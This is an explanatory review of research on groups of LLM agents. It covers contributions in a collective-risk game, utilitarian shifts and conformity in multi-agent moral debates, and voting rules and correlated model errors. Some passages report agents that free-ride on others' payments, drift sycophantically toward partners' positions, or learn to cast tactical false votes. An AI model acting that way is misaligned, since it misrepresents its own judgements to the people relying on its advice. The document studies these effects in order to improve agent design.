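Four of the five models had all of their 240 agents contribute something at zero risk. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed nothing at zero risk and about 20 at every other level, so its contributions depended on whether there was a risk but not on how large it was. People playing the original game did respond to the size of the risk. Half of the human groups reached the target at *p* = 0.9, and none did at *p* = 0.1.

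The success rate doesn't show how differently the agents played. Gemini and Grok both reached the target every time, but Grok's groups typically reached it around round seven, and each agent then contributed another 13 units unnecessarily. Qwen agents usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth. They reached the target in only 2 of 110 games, but would have reached it in every game if they had contributed as much in the tenth round as in the ninth. Most groups of people also narrowly missed the target, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*.

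GPT-5.6 Luna failed for a different reason. Across all games with the original prompt, it skipped the last payment 2% of the time when the group needed it, but 53% of the time when the others could reach the target without it by paying 2 each. Skipping is sensible for one agent in that position, but all six copies can make the same choice and miss the target. Its groups succeeded in 92% of games when they entered the last round exactly on schedule, but in only 27% when they were ahead.

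Some LLMs in other experiments also cooperate regardless of the situation. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares 100 rounds with the same partner and 100 rounds with changing partners. People earned 212 units on average with a fixed partner and 157 with changing ones. A Qwen model cooperated every time and earned 300 units in each condition.

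### Stating the goal changes more than neutral wording

The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and told agents that the group "must" reach 120. A model might have treated this as an instruction, so *Cooperation Without Adaptation* also tests a neutral prompt without these phrases. A third prompt keeps the neutral wording and adds that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". The average contributions were:

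| | Neutral, *p* = 0 | Goal stated, *p* = 0 | Goal stated, *p* = 0.1 | Goal stated, *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Neutral wording made little difference at zero risk. Stating the goal reduced contributions sharply for three of the four models that had been paying, which suggests that they had taken the group's target as their aim. But with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 at *p* = 0.1, although strong caution could explain that.

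The researchers tried only one version of the goal and never asked agents to maximise the group's payoff, which at zero risk would also require contributing nothing. It is therefore unclear whether the models responded to having an explicit goal or to its selfish content.

The original prompt also hinted twice at an equal split. Without the hints, no model contributed significantly less on average, so the hints were not why the models contributed. Removing them led some models to contribute more. Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.8. Its success rate rose from 0% to 100%, which a test that recorded only success would have counted as a great improvement, but its expected payoff fell from 10.8 to 5.2.

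Two further rewordings, and a setting that makes the models' replies less random, changed the average contribution of every model except Grok by at most 1 unit. One of the rewordings lowered Grok's contribution from 35.1 to 20.6.

### Correct answers do not ensure good play

A model might contribute at low risk because it cannot work out the odds. To check this, the researchers repeated some games and questioned one agent in each, using separate calls that did not affect play. All the models answered every question about the rules correctly. The researchers also asked the agents which plan has the higher average payoff, contributing 2 every round and reaching the target or contributing nothing and missing it.

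Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. All three usually changed their answer when the risk changed, but their contributions stayed about the same. The agents that answered the questions contributed an average of 20.1 units at *p* = 0.1 and 20.3 at *p* = 0.9. Qwen always answered that contributing nothing pays more, which is wrong at high risk, but it still contributed 18 units.

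This result means that a quiz about a game cannot replace watching a model play it. It does not prove that the three models knew the best move and ignored it, because the question gave them two complete outcomes to compare, while a player has to guess what the others will do. A cautious agent could also answer correctly and still prefer the safer plan.

*Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a similar gap in economists' terms. A model's stated preference is the principle it gives in reply to a general question, and its revealed preference is what it chooses in a concrete situation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that researchers have begun to study models' choices because these often differ from stated preferences.

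The gap between models' answers and their play does not always run in the same direction. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used LLMs' answers to estimate their preferences, then predicted how they would play. In every game, all the models earned more for themselves than predicted. In the collective-risk game, by contrast, models answered that keeping the money would pay more at low risk, then gave half of it away. The questions in the first study were about preferences and those in the second were about payoffs, so the results are not directly comparable, but neither study supports using answers as a substitute for observing play.

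A default can also come from human behaviour in the training data. Bin Tareaf tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. Normally, both get nothing after a rejection, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In a changed version, the responder received 40 points for rejecting, so it would earn more by rejecting any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models set the correct threshold, and it was the only one trained to reason. Qwen3-32B rejected offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, so its threshold was close to the human one and it earned fewer points than it could have. A single reasoning model is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning training solves the problem.

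### Models respond to partners more than to risk

In the next experiment in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, one model played with five scripted partners. The partners either contributed a fixed amount every round (0, 2 or 4) or copied the group's average from the previous round. The researchers found the best reply by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves.

The best reply is to contribute nothing both when the partners always contribute 0, because the pool cannot reach 120, and when they always contribute 4, because the pool will reach 120 without the model's contribution. No model did so in any of these 500 games. Across all 1,000 games with scripted partners, the models played only 186 perfectly, and in each of those the best reply was to contribute the usual 20.

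An agent that does not know its partners are scripted might reasonably contribute early on to see how they respond, but this does not justify contributing after the outcome is certain. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost stopped at that point, averaging at most 1.1 more units. With partners who never contributed, Qwen contributed another 12.1 units and Grok another 11.1. With partners who always contributed 4, Qwen contributed another 8.1 and Grok another 16.2. The prompt did not show the running total, so some of these extra contributions may be due to arithmetic errors, although the other three models mostly avoided them.

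The models did respond to the situation. When partners gave a fixed amount, the type of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions for every model except Grok. Risk explained at most 5%, even including its interaction with partner type, whereas it would explain half of the variation for a player that always chose the best reply. A simple program trained to predict each model's next move from the state of the game was right between 87% and 99% of the time, and removing the risk level from its inputs barely changed its accuracy.

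### One unreliable agent can make a reliable group fail

Most groups of deployed agents will include different models, so the researchers tested every pair of models in every proportion. Six Gemini agents always reached the target, but when Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini agents split the target equally and contribute no more than it requires, so a single missed contribution of 2 units makes the group fail.

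Five Claude agents with one Qwen agent succeeded in all 30 games, because Claude usually contributes slightly more than its share. One Grok agent was enough for a group with five Qwen agents to reach the target in 25 of 30 games. Contributing extra is wasteful among reliable partners, but it protects the group from unreliable ones. It also encourages others to contribute less. When grouped with five Grok agents, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 10.5 units on average. A self-play test would not show either effect.

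### Copying the highest earner can favour the wrong model

Finally, the researchers calculated which model would take over if agents copied others that earned more. Each agent compares itself with a randomly chosen agent and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), where *d* is the other agent's lead in expected payoff. A lead of 1 unit gives a 73% chance of copying. New models enter rarely, so one model usually takes over the whole population before another enters.

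With a population of six, all the agents play in the same group. An agent that contributes less than the others always has a higher expected payoff if *p* is below 1, even if it causes the group to fail. This favours Qwen, which was the most common model in the long run at all three risk levels tested. At *p* = 0.9, the populations produced by copying would reach the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% if someone chose the model at random.

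With a population of 30, agents play in many different groups, and the result at high risk reverses. Suppose one Qwen agent enters a population of Gemini agents at *p* = 0.9. In a group with five Gemini agents, Qwen earns 9.5 on average and the others earn 9.2. But each Gemini agent has only a 5-in-29 chance of being in Qwen's group, and earns 20 otherwise. Gemini therefore averages about 18.1 across the population, and other agents rarely copy Qwen. Gemini takes over at *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, and its groups always reach the target, but Qwen still wins at *p* = 0.1.

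The change happens as soon as the population reaches seven or eight agents, so comparing agents only with members of their own group favours Qwen. But the winner also depends on the other assumptions. When copying is a tenth as sensitive to payoffs, GPT-5.6 Luna narrowly leads in the population of six at *p* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9. The payoffs come from games with the original prompt. Under other prompts, the share of Qwen agents that skipped the last payment ranged from 41% to 100%, so different wording could change the winner.

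## How discussion changes a group's moral judgement

The players in the collective-risk game could see each other's contributions but could not talk. Agents that jointly advise a hospital or settle a complaint would read each other's arguments before deciding, and this can change what they decide. To measure the change, researchers need to know how the same agents would have judged the case without discussion.

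### One discussion from start to finish

In a full test, each agent judges a dilemma privately, the agents exchange arguments over several rounds, the group gives its answer, and each agent judges the dilemma privately again. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this design and includes the full text of one discussion between two agents. In the dilemma they discussed, an enemy doctor who performs fatal experiments orders a parent to hand over one of two children, and will take both if the parent refuses. The agents rated handing over one child from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

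| | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Private, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| **Agent 2** | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Neither agent lowered its rating. Agent 1 first argued that the parent was acting under duress, and Agent 2 praised this argument and gave a rating one point higher. In round 2, Agent 2 added that the choice could be an act of "moral resilience", and both agents repeated the phrase until the end. They kept calling the choice deeply troubling, but neither developed the case against it. Agent 2 raised its rating from 5 to 6 after suggesting that people can grow through trauma.

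Neither agent's rating went back down in private at the end, when the two no longer had to agree, which shows that they were not just compromising in public. To isolate the effect of the group, researchers compare private ratings given after a discussion with private ratings the same model gives on the same dilemma without a discussion. Keshmirian and colleagues took the ratings without discussion from separate runs, so no agent entered a discussion with an earlier answer to defend.

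That precaution matters because a model may defend a position just because the prompt presents it as the model's own. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave models positions they had not favoured. GPT-4o adopted the position in 90% of trials when the prompt called it the model's own previous answer, but in only 29% when the prompt said that some people found it reasonable. Five other models, most of them newer, adopted their supposed previous answer in 12% to 42% of trials.

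The comparison still varies both discussion and the amount of writing. A lone agent wrote one argument, while a group member wrote six, read its partners' replies and then wrote a seventh. Some of the shift could therefore come from writing about the dilemma at length. Having a lone agent write seven arguments in a row would show how much, but the study did not include this condition.

### Groups accept more harm to save others

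Keshmirian and colleagues tested six models in pairs and groups of three, each made up of copies of the same model. They looked for a utilitarian shift, which is greater approval of actions that benefit the most people even when they break a moral rule. Every discussion lasted six rounds, and the team ran each trial three times.

In the personal dilemmas, someone has to harm a person directly to save others, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. Groups rated these actions as more acceptable than lone agents did, with a log odds ratio of 0.594. This means that being in a group multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by 1.81. If a lone agent had a 30% chance of rating an action 5 or higher, an agent in a group would have about a 44% chance. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is less direct, such as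 flipping a switch. Pairs and groups of three did not differ significantly.

All six models shifted in the same direction, but by different amounts. The last column shows the result of applying each model's coefficient to the same 30% starting point.

| Model | Coefficient | A 30% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.65 | 69% |
| Qwen3 | 1.23 | 59% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.80 | 49% |
| QwQ | 0.69 | 46% |
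| Qwen 2.5 | 0.68 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.57 | 43% |

GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three. Agents acting alone gave average ratings from 2.66 (GPT-4.1) to 3.56 (QwQ), all below the neutral point of 4. A higher rating in a group can therefore mean weaker disapproval rather than approval.

The direction of the change also depends on the dilemmas. In a separate set comparing harmful actions with harmful inaction, Qwen 2.5 groups approved of the actions less than lone agents did, and GPT-4.1 groups approved of the inaction less.

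### Human groups shift for a different reason

Groups of people also become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas. Keshmirian and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Rokosz and others, who used a questionnaire that varies whether an action has the best consequences and whether it breaks a moral rule. This separates three possible causes of the shift: more attention to consequences, less respect for moral rules, and less reluctance to act. In human groups, only attention to consequences increased.

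The average across the LLM groups looked similar, because approval rose significantly only for actions that had the best consequences and broke no rule. But the individual models did not follow this pattern. GPT-4.1 groups became more approving only when the action with the best consequences broke a rule. Llama 3.3 groups became more approving even of some actions with the worst consequences, a change that attention to consequences cannot explain.

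Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that some models became more impartial, giving strangers the same weight as friends, but the evidence for this is weak. They report an overall rise in impartial concern, but their estimates for individual models are negative for five of the six. The estimates for willingness to harm someone as a means to a good end are positive for five of the six. Taken at face value, the individual estimates suggest that groups became more willing to cause harm, not more impartial. The evidence for the utilitarian shift in personal dilemmas is therefore much stronger than the evidence for what caused it.

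Agents also expressed more approval in groups than alone. An automatic classifier labelled 33% of arguments in groups as approving, compared with 12% of lone agents' arguments, and 1% as disapproving, compared with 4%. Agents that keep praising each other's reasoning, as the two in the example did, may be less likely to move back down the scale, though the study did not test this explanation.

### Newer models resist a majority better than a unanimous group

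These six models date from 2024 and 2025. Wang and Koch tested several newer ones, although they asked a different question. A model rated one of 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, read arguments from three other agents, then rated it again. They assigned the other agents' positions and measured how much probability the model gave to its first answer before and after reading the arguments.

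Five of the seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, became more confident in their first answer when one agent supported it and two opposed it. When all three agents opposed it, the probability that GPT-5.4 assigned to its first answer fell by 0.38 and Qwen-3.7-Max's fell by 0.13, while GPT-5.4-mini's rose by 0.25. The two weakest models became steadily less confident in their first answer as opposition grew. When all three agents opposed them, they assigned it a probability below one half in 91.5% of trials, compared with 41.5% for the other five models.

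Wang and Koch did not test whether discussion moves models towards accepting harm, so their results do not replicate the utilitarian shift. But the results suggest that a group's make-up matters. In a pair, an agent whose partner disagrees has no ally, which is the position in which GPT-5.4 yielded most. Adding one agent that defends the minority view might therefore reduce the shift, and Keshmirian and colleagues also recommend testing dissenting voices.

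Another experiment by Wang and Koch may explain why the ratings in the example rose in small steps. When an argument supported a rating one or two points from the model's own, the model typically moved 30% to 50% of the way towards it. When the rating was four or more points away, the model moved only 7% to 24%. A partner whose rating is always one point above the model's may therefore be more persuasive than one who starts at 7.

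### Answering first or second

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested whether the order in which agents speak affects the verdict. They ran over 30,000 debates about 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the conflicts that had most divided the forum's users. In each debate, two or three models assigned blame to the person who posted, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. A debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds.

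In the simultaneous version, the models answer without seeing each other's verdicts for that round. In the sequential version, each model sees the verdicts of those before it. GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict in the simultaneous version, doing so in 3.1% of debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% of debates with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. In the sequential version, however, earlier verdicts influenced GPT-4.1 the most. One earlier vote for a verdict multiplied the odds that GPT-4.1 would choose it by 9.2, enough to raise a 30% chance to about 80%. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini and 1.03, or almost no effect, for Claude.

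The order in which GPT-4.1 and Claude answered changed how often they agreed in the first round of their debates. They agreed 66% of the time when they answered simultaneously, nearly 90% of the time when GPT-4.1 answered second, and only about 40% of the time when Claude answered second.

GPT-4.1 may be easy to influence before it gives a verdict and hard to influence afterwards, which could explain both results. When the models answer simultaneously, it has already given its verdict by the time it sees another view. DeepSeek-V3.2 also rarely changed its verdict, but an earlier vote roughly halved the odds that it would choose the same one.

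Frequent changes of verdict do not guarantee agreement. Llama 3.1 8B changed its verdict in 45% of debates, more than any other model, yet 28% to 31% of its debates ended without agreement. When told to value consensus as much as correctness, the three main models changed their verdicts more often but did not agree more often. Failure to agree may not reflect moral disagreement, since LLM agents can fail to agree even on a morally neutral number.

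Sachdeva and van Nuenen also checked whether models that agreed on a verdict gave similar reasons. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values, such as honesty or personal autonomy. The overlap between the models' values rose by 30% to 60% in simultaneous debates that moved from disagreement to consensus, but by only 6% to 17% in those that never reached consensus. Models that came to agree on a verdict therefore usually became more similar in their reasons too, although a model may adopt its opponent's reasons to justify a verdict it has already accepted.

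The team ran each debate only once, and newer models have replaced the main three. The exact figures may no longer apply, but the reversal in GPT-4.1 is a good reason to test any model in the speaking order its developers plan to use.

### The order of considerations

Speaking order also determines which considerations come first, which can affect a model's verdict even when no other agent has voted. The Centre for Human Progress's *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) describes an experiment by Tennant and others in which four frontier models judged cases that presented the same considerations in different orders. The models changed their moral judgements in 0% to 22% of cases.

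A model's verdict also depends on whether it explains itself before or after giving the verdict. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models to assign blame in Reddit conflicts. Asking for the explanation first instead of second changed 22.8% of verdicts. Repeating an identical prompt changed about 8.3%, so chance explains only part of the effect. The real difference between these figures may be somewhat smaller, because the sample for the first contained extra cases with shared or no blame, where verdicts are least stable. Four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the researchers varied the prompt format. The order of explanation and verdict cannot explain the utilitarian shift, because Keshmirian and colleagues asked for the argument before the rating both in groups and alone.

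The wording of the question can also make a lone model look more or less utilitarian. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested four OpenAI models on whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. GPT-4o gave few utilitarian answers to "Should I...?", mainly because it refused to give advice. When he asked whether the action was morally permissible, all four models tended to approve. A group can therefore appear to shift simply because it was asked a slightly different question than a lone agent was.

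People's moral judgements also depend on the order of scenarios and the wording of questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that nobody has settled whether these effects are larger in LLMs. Researchers can measure them by running each discussion again with the speakers and considerations in reverse order.

### From 6% to 95% consensus

The rules for ending a discussion can affect agreement even more than the speaking order. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) gave three agents different roles in a dilemma: the person who decides, the person most affected and a third party. They tried four designs, each giving the agents more help to agree than the one before. All four used the same five scenarios, including one about a whistleblower at a drug company and another about an engineer working on self-driving cars.

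| Design | All three agents agree |
|---|---|
| Agents debate for three rounds and choose from a fixed list of actions | 6% |
| Agents can propose new actions, and a moderator drafts a compromise | 9% |
| Agents see the compromise and can accept it, accept it with changes or reject it | 0% |
| The moderator adds the changes they asked for, and agents can only accept or reject | 95.1% |

The 95.1% figure is 78 of the 82 debates that reached the final vote. The other 18 of the 100 debates did not produce a compromise to vote on. Counting those as failures gives 78%, which is still a large increase.

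In the third design, no agent rejected the compromise, but every agent wanted a different change. In the fourth, the moderator included almost all the requests, an average of 2.98 out of 3, and the agents could no longer ask for more changes. Either difference, or both, could explain the increase. To find out, the researchers could let agents request changes to the improved proposal. They could also put the original compromise to a yes-or-no vote.

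The result could reasonably be called agreement, because the agents had stated their objections, the moderator had answered them, and the agents could still refuse. Four of the 246 votes were rejections, all from agents in the affected or third-party roles, in debates where a change for one party harmed another. People often settle disputes this way, by accepting a proposal that nobody would have chosen alone.

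But an agent can accept a proposal without believing that it is right, since a yes vote may mean that the agent considers the plan ideal or barely tolerable. Cooper and Velásquez did not report private ratings after the vote, which would have separated these cases. The agents were also only playing the affected people, and the researchers warn that agreement among agents "is not stakeholder consent".

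A yes-or-no question can also bias a model towards one answer. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 moral dilemmas, varying the wording, the order of the options and their labels. Some models tended to choose a particular word or position. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning tended to approve whatever the question proposed, even with neutral labels, and this bias was 42% as strong as the largest possible. A group of such agents could accept a proposal unanimously partly because the question was whether to accept it. Huang did not test GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-4o, the two models that voted in the five-scenario debates, so the size of this effect in those votes is unknown.

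Huang also found a way to avoid the problem. The models stated their decisions in their own words, and two other models recorded which side each had chosen. The two recorders agreed 99.3% of the time and never recorded opposite decisions. Researchers could collect agents' decisions the same way at the end of a group discussion, and would also see which agents accepted a proposal reluctantly.

### Judging the change without a correct answer

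Researchers can check whether discussion moved a group towards the right answer to a mathematics problem, but a moral dilemma often has no agreed answer. A utilitarian would consider a higher rating in the dilemma about the two children an improvement, while someone who believes that a parent must never hand over a child would not. A change in the rating is not in itself a defect, because the purpose of discussion is to hear arguments that one has missed.

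Researchers can assess a group's consistency without choosing a moral theory. If the order in which agents speak changes whether the group blames the writer or the other party, its verdict depends on something irrelevant to who was at fault. However, a group can be consistent and still be wrong, and conformity can keep a large population holding a bad position for a long time.

Researchers can also examine the reasoning behind a decision. Cooper and Velásquez found that a lone model's reasoning mentioned at most one affected person in 15% to 31% of answers when the model was prompted only to think step by step, but in no more than 1.2% when the prompt also required it to list everyone affected, the consequences and the uncertainties. A decision that overlooks the people it harms is worse by most moral standards, but listing them does not ensure that the model gives their interests enough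 weight.

To judge the decision itself, researchers have to choose a standard and state it before the discussion starts. The Centre for Human Progress plans to do this, using explicit standards of fairness to judge the norms that agents settle on. If a hospital forbids staff to take a ventilator from a patient who still needs it, researchers could count how often agents recommend breaking that rule before and after the discussion. A utilitarian who rejects the rule could still use the count.

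## How votes and agreement protocols produce one decision

Agents may still disagree after a discussion, but a hospital that asks them for advice needs one decision. The designer therefore has to choose a rule for combining their judgements, and different rules can turn the same judgements into different decisions.

### Counting votes, ranks and scores

Suppose a hospital has too few ventilators and five agents consider three policies. The hospital can leave each ventilator with the patient who has it (Keep), move it to the patient with the best chances (Move), or draw lots (Lots). Three agents rank the policies Keep, Move, Lots, and the other two rank them Move, Lots, Keep. Each agent also scores every policy from 0 to 10.

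| | Score from each of the three | Score from each of the two | First choices | Borda points | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | 6 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 3.6 |
| **Move** | 5 | 10 | 2 | 7 | 7.0 |
| **Lots** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |

Keep wins a majority vote because more than half of the agents put it first. Move wins under the Borda count, a form of ranked voting that gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a third. Move also has the highest average score, but that result depends on how strongly the agents feel. If the three agents who prefer Keep scored it 10, Move 1 and Lots 0, and the other two scored Move 6, Lots 5 and Keep 4, the rankings would be the same but Keep would have the highest average.

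Averaging uses the most information, but it requires every agent to mean the same thing by a point. Adding two points to all of one agent's scores doesn't change which policy wins, but spreading those scores more widely gives that agent more influence. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, describe the same problem when the voters are moral theories, since a theory that measures value in smaller units gets undue weight. They doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and rule-based ethics share a scale.

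### When every option loses to another

Now suppose that there are only three agents, with these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1** | Keep | Move | Lots |
| **Agent 2** | Move | Lots | Keep |
| **Agent 3** | Lots | Keep | Move |

Agents 1 and 3 prefer Keep to Move, agents 1 and 2 prefer Move to Lots, and agents 2 and 3 prefer Lots to Keep. Every policy therefore loses to another by two votes to one, although each agent's ranking is consistent. Counting first choices gives a three-way tie, and so does the Borda count.

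A protocol could break the tie by holding one vote between two policies and another between the winner and the third. If Keep and Move go first, Keep wins and then loses to Lots. If Move and Lots go first, Move wins and then loses to Keep. The policy that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the outcome, even though every vote is fair.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule avoids all such problems. His theorem covers rules that take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce a ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

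- **Pareto.** If every voter prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's choice between two options does not depend on whether a third is available.
- **Non-dictatorship.** No single voter always determines the result.

The three agents' preferences show how the conditions conflict. If a tie-break selects Keep and the hospital then withdraws Move, a majority vote would change the decision from Keep to Lots, because two of the three agents prefer Lots. The decision would change even though the hospital withdrew only a policy that had already lost.

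| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| **Majority vote on each pair** | A consistent group ranking, since the results can go in a circle |
| **Most first choices** | Independence, since a new option can split the votes of a similar one |
| **Borda count** | Independence |
| **Average score** | The use of rankings alone, since it needs scores on a common scale |
| **One agent decides** | Non-dictatorship |

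The Borda count fails in the five-agent example too. Move beats Keep by 7 points to 6, but if the hospital withdraws Lots, Keep beats Move by three votes to two. Lots could not have won, because every agent preferred Move to it. This weakness matters most when agents can propose their own options, as in some of Cooper and Velásquez's debates, because an agent could change the winner by proposing something nobody would choose. Averaging has the same weakness if the designer rescales each agent's scores to run from 0 to 10, because a new worst option changes the other scores.

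Majority voting can still give consistent results despite Arrow's theorem. One such case is when the options lie along a line, such as how readily a hospital moves ventilators, and each agent prefers options closer to its favourite. If the number of agents is odd, majority votes then cannot produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

### Voting tactically

Agents can also misreport their preferences. Under the Borda count, the three agents that favour Keep can win by pretending to rank Move last. Keep then gets 6 points, Lots 5 and Move 4. The tactic is risky because it leaves Lots, which no agent ranks first, only one point behind. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that when at least three options can win, every voting rule sometimes rewards a false vote, unless the rule involves chance or one voter always decides the result.

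Ecoffet and Lehman gave each moral theory a budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions and trained it to get the outcomes it valued most. The theories learned to vote tactically. A theory could spend its whole budget on an action it only slightly preferred, and a compromise that was no theory's first choice could not win. To prevent these problems, Ecoffet and Lehman rescaled the theories' values to have the same spread and calculated the votes directly from them. A developer cannot read an LLM agent's preferences so easily, and asking for them is unreliable because models' answers often differ from their choices in games.

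### When a majority is more accurate than its members

A vote can also help a group find a correct answer. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose that three agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784, or 78.4%.

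With nine such agents, the majority is right about 90% of the time, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. By the same result, called the jury theorem, the majority becomes less accurate as the group grows if the agents do worse than chance. With three agents that are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's original assumptions, which include two options, equally competent voters who do better than chance, and votes that do not influence each other or share an outside influence. Equal competence is not essential, but independence is. Suppose that on half of all questions the nine agents share the same thinking and all give one answer, which is right 70% of the time. On the other half they judge independently. The majority is then right in

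0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 90% = 80%

of cases. More agents would help only with the second half of the questions, so even a million could not raise the accuracy above 85%.

This assumption fails for copies of one model because their shared training gives them the same blind spots. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, repeating an identical prompt rarely changed a model's verdict, so nine copies would mostly cast the same vote. Discussion before the vote makes the votes even less independent, since agents respond to each other's arguments.

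Shared errors also make unanimity misleading. Nine independent agents with 70% accuracy would all be wrong together only about once in 50,000 questions, but nine copies of one agent could be wrong together far more often. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) points out that the user sees the same unanimous vote whether all the advisers are right or all are wrong. Disagreement need not be a bad sign. With 20 independent advisers that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers dissent in about 61% of cases.

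### Different models make the same mistakes

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was right between 64% and 72% of the time on the main set of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time, but the panel's vote was right only 72.0% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question on average.

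Kohli converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of independent votes. It averaged 0.391, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the judges always err together. The nine votes were therefore worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never bring the total above 2.6.

More recent models have also failed on the same questions in tests. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have selected a correct answer to those. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions,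 but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong option.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to voting because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results, whereas a developer may not know in advance which model to trust. In Kohli's main test, the vote barely beat the best judge, at 71.8%, but it beat the average judge by about 4.5 percentage points. A vote can protect against picking a poor model, even if it improves little on a good one.

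More accurate models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more similar errors. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured the benefit of pairing models from different families. They estimated from each model's internal activity whether it accepted a claim as true. Errors were less correlated in mixed-family pairs than in same-family pairs (0.26 compared with 0.36), but both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another method of reading the activity, the mixed pairs did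 slightly worse. The number of shared errors also depends on how often each model is wrong, so a more accurate partner can help more than a more different one.

### Voting when there is no correct answer

The jury theorem applies only if there is a correct answer that the voters are more likely than not to find. For a moral dilemma without an agreed answer, no one can measure whether an agent is right 70% of the time. Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer for each pair of sentences. A researcher could do the same for moral dilemmas, but the test would measure how well the agents predict public opinion.

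Gorbett and colleagues check for errors without an answer key by presenting a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Researchers could ask agents separately whether the hospital may move the ventilator and whether it may not. But the check cannot detect agents that are consistently wrong. In the models' written answers to factual questions, it caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted.

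Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, instead used public opinion as the standard. They designed an early voting system for a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. It has four steps:

1. People compare pairs of possible accidents on a website called Moral Machine. About 1.3 million people made 18.25 million comparisons.
2. The system learns a model of each person's preferences from features such as the number and age of the victims.
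3. It combines these into one model of the whole population.
4. In an emergency, it uses this model to predict how people would rank the available outcomes, then applies a voting rule.

The car would hold this vote only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter.

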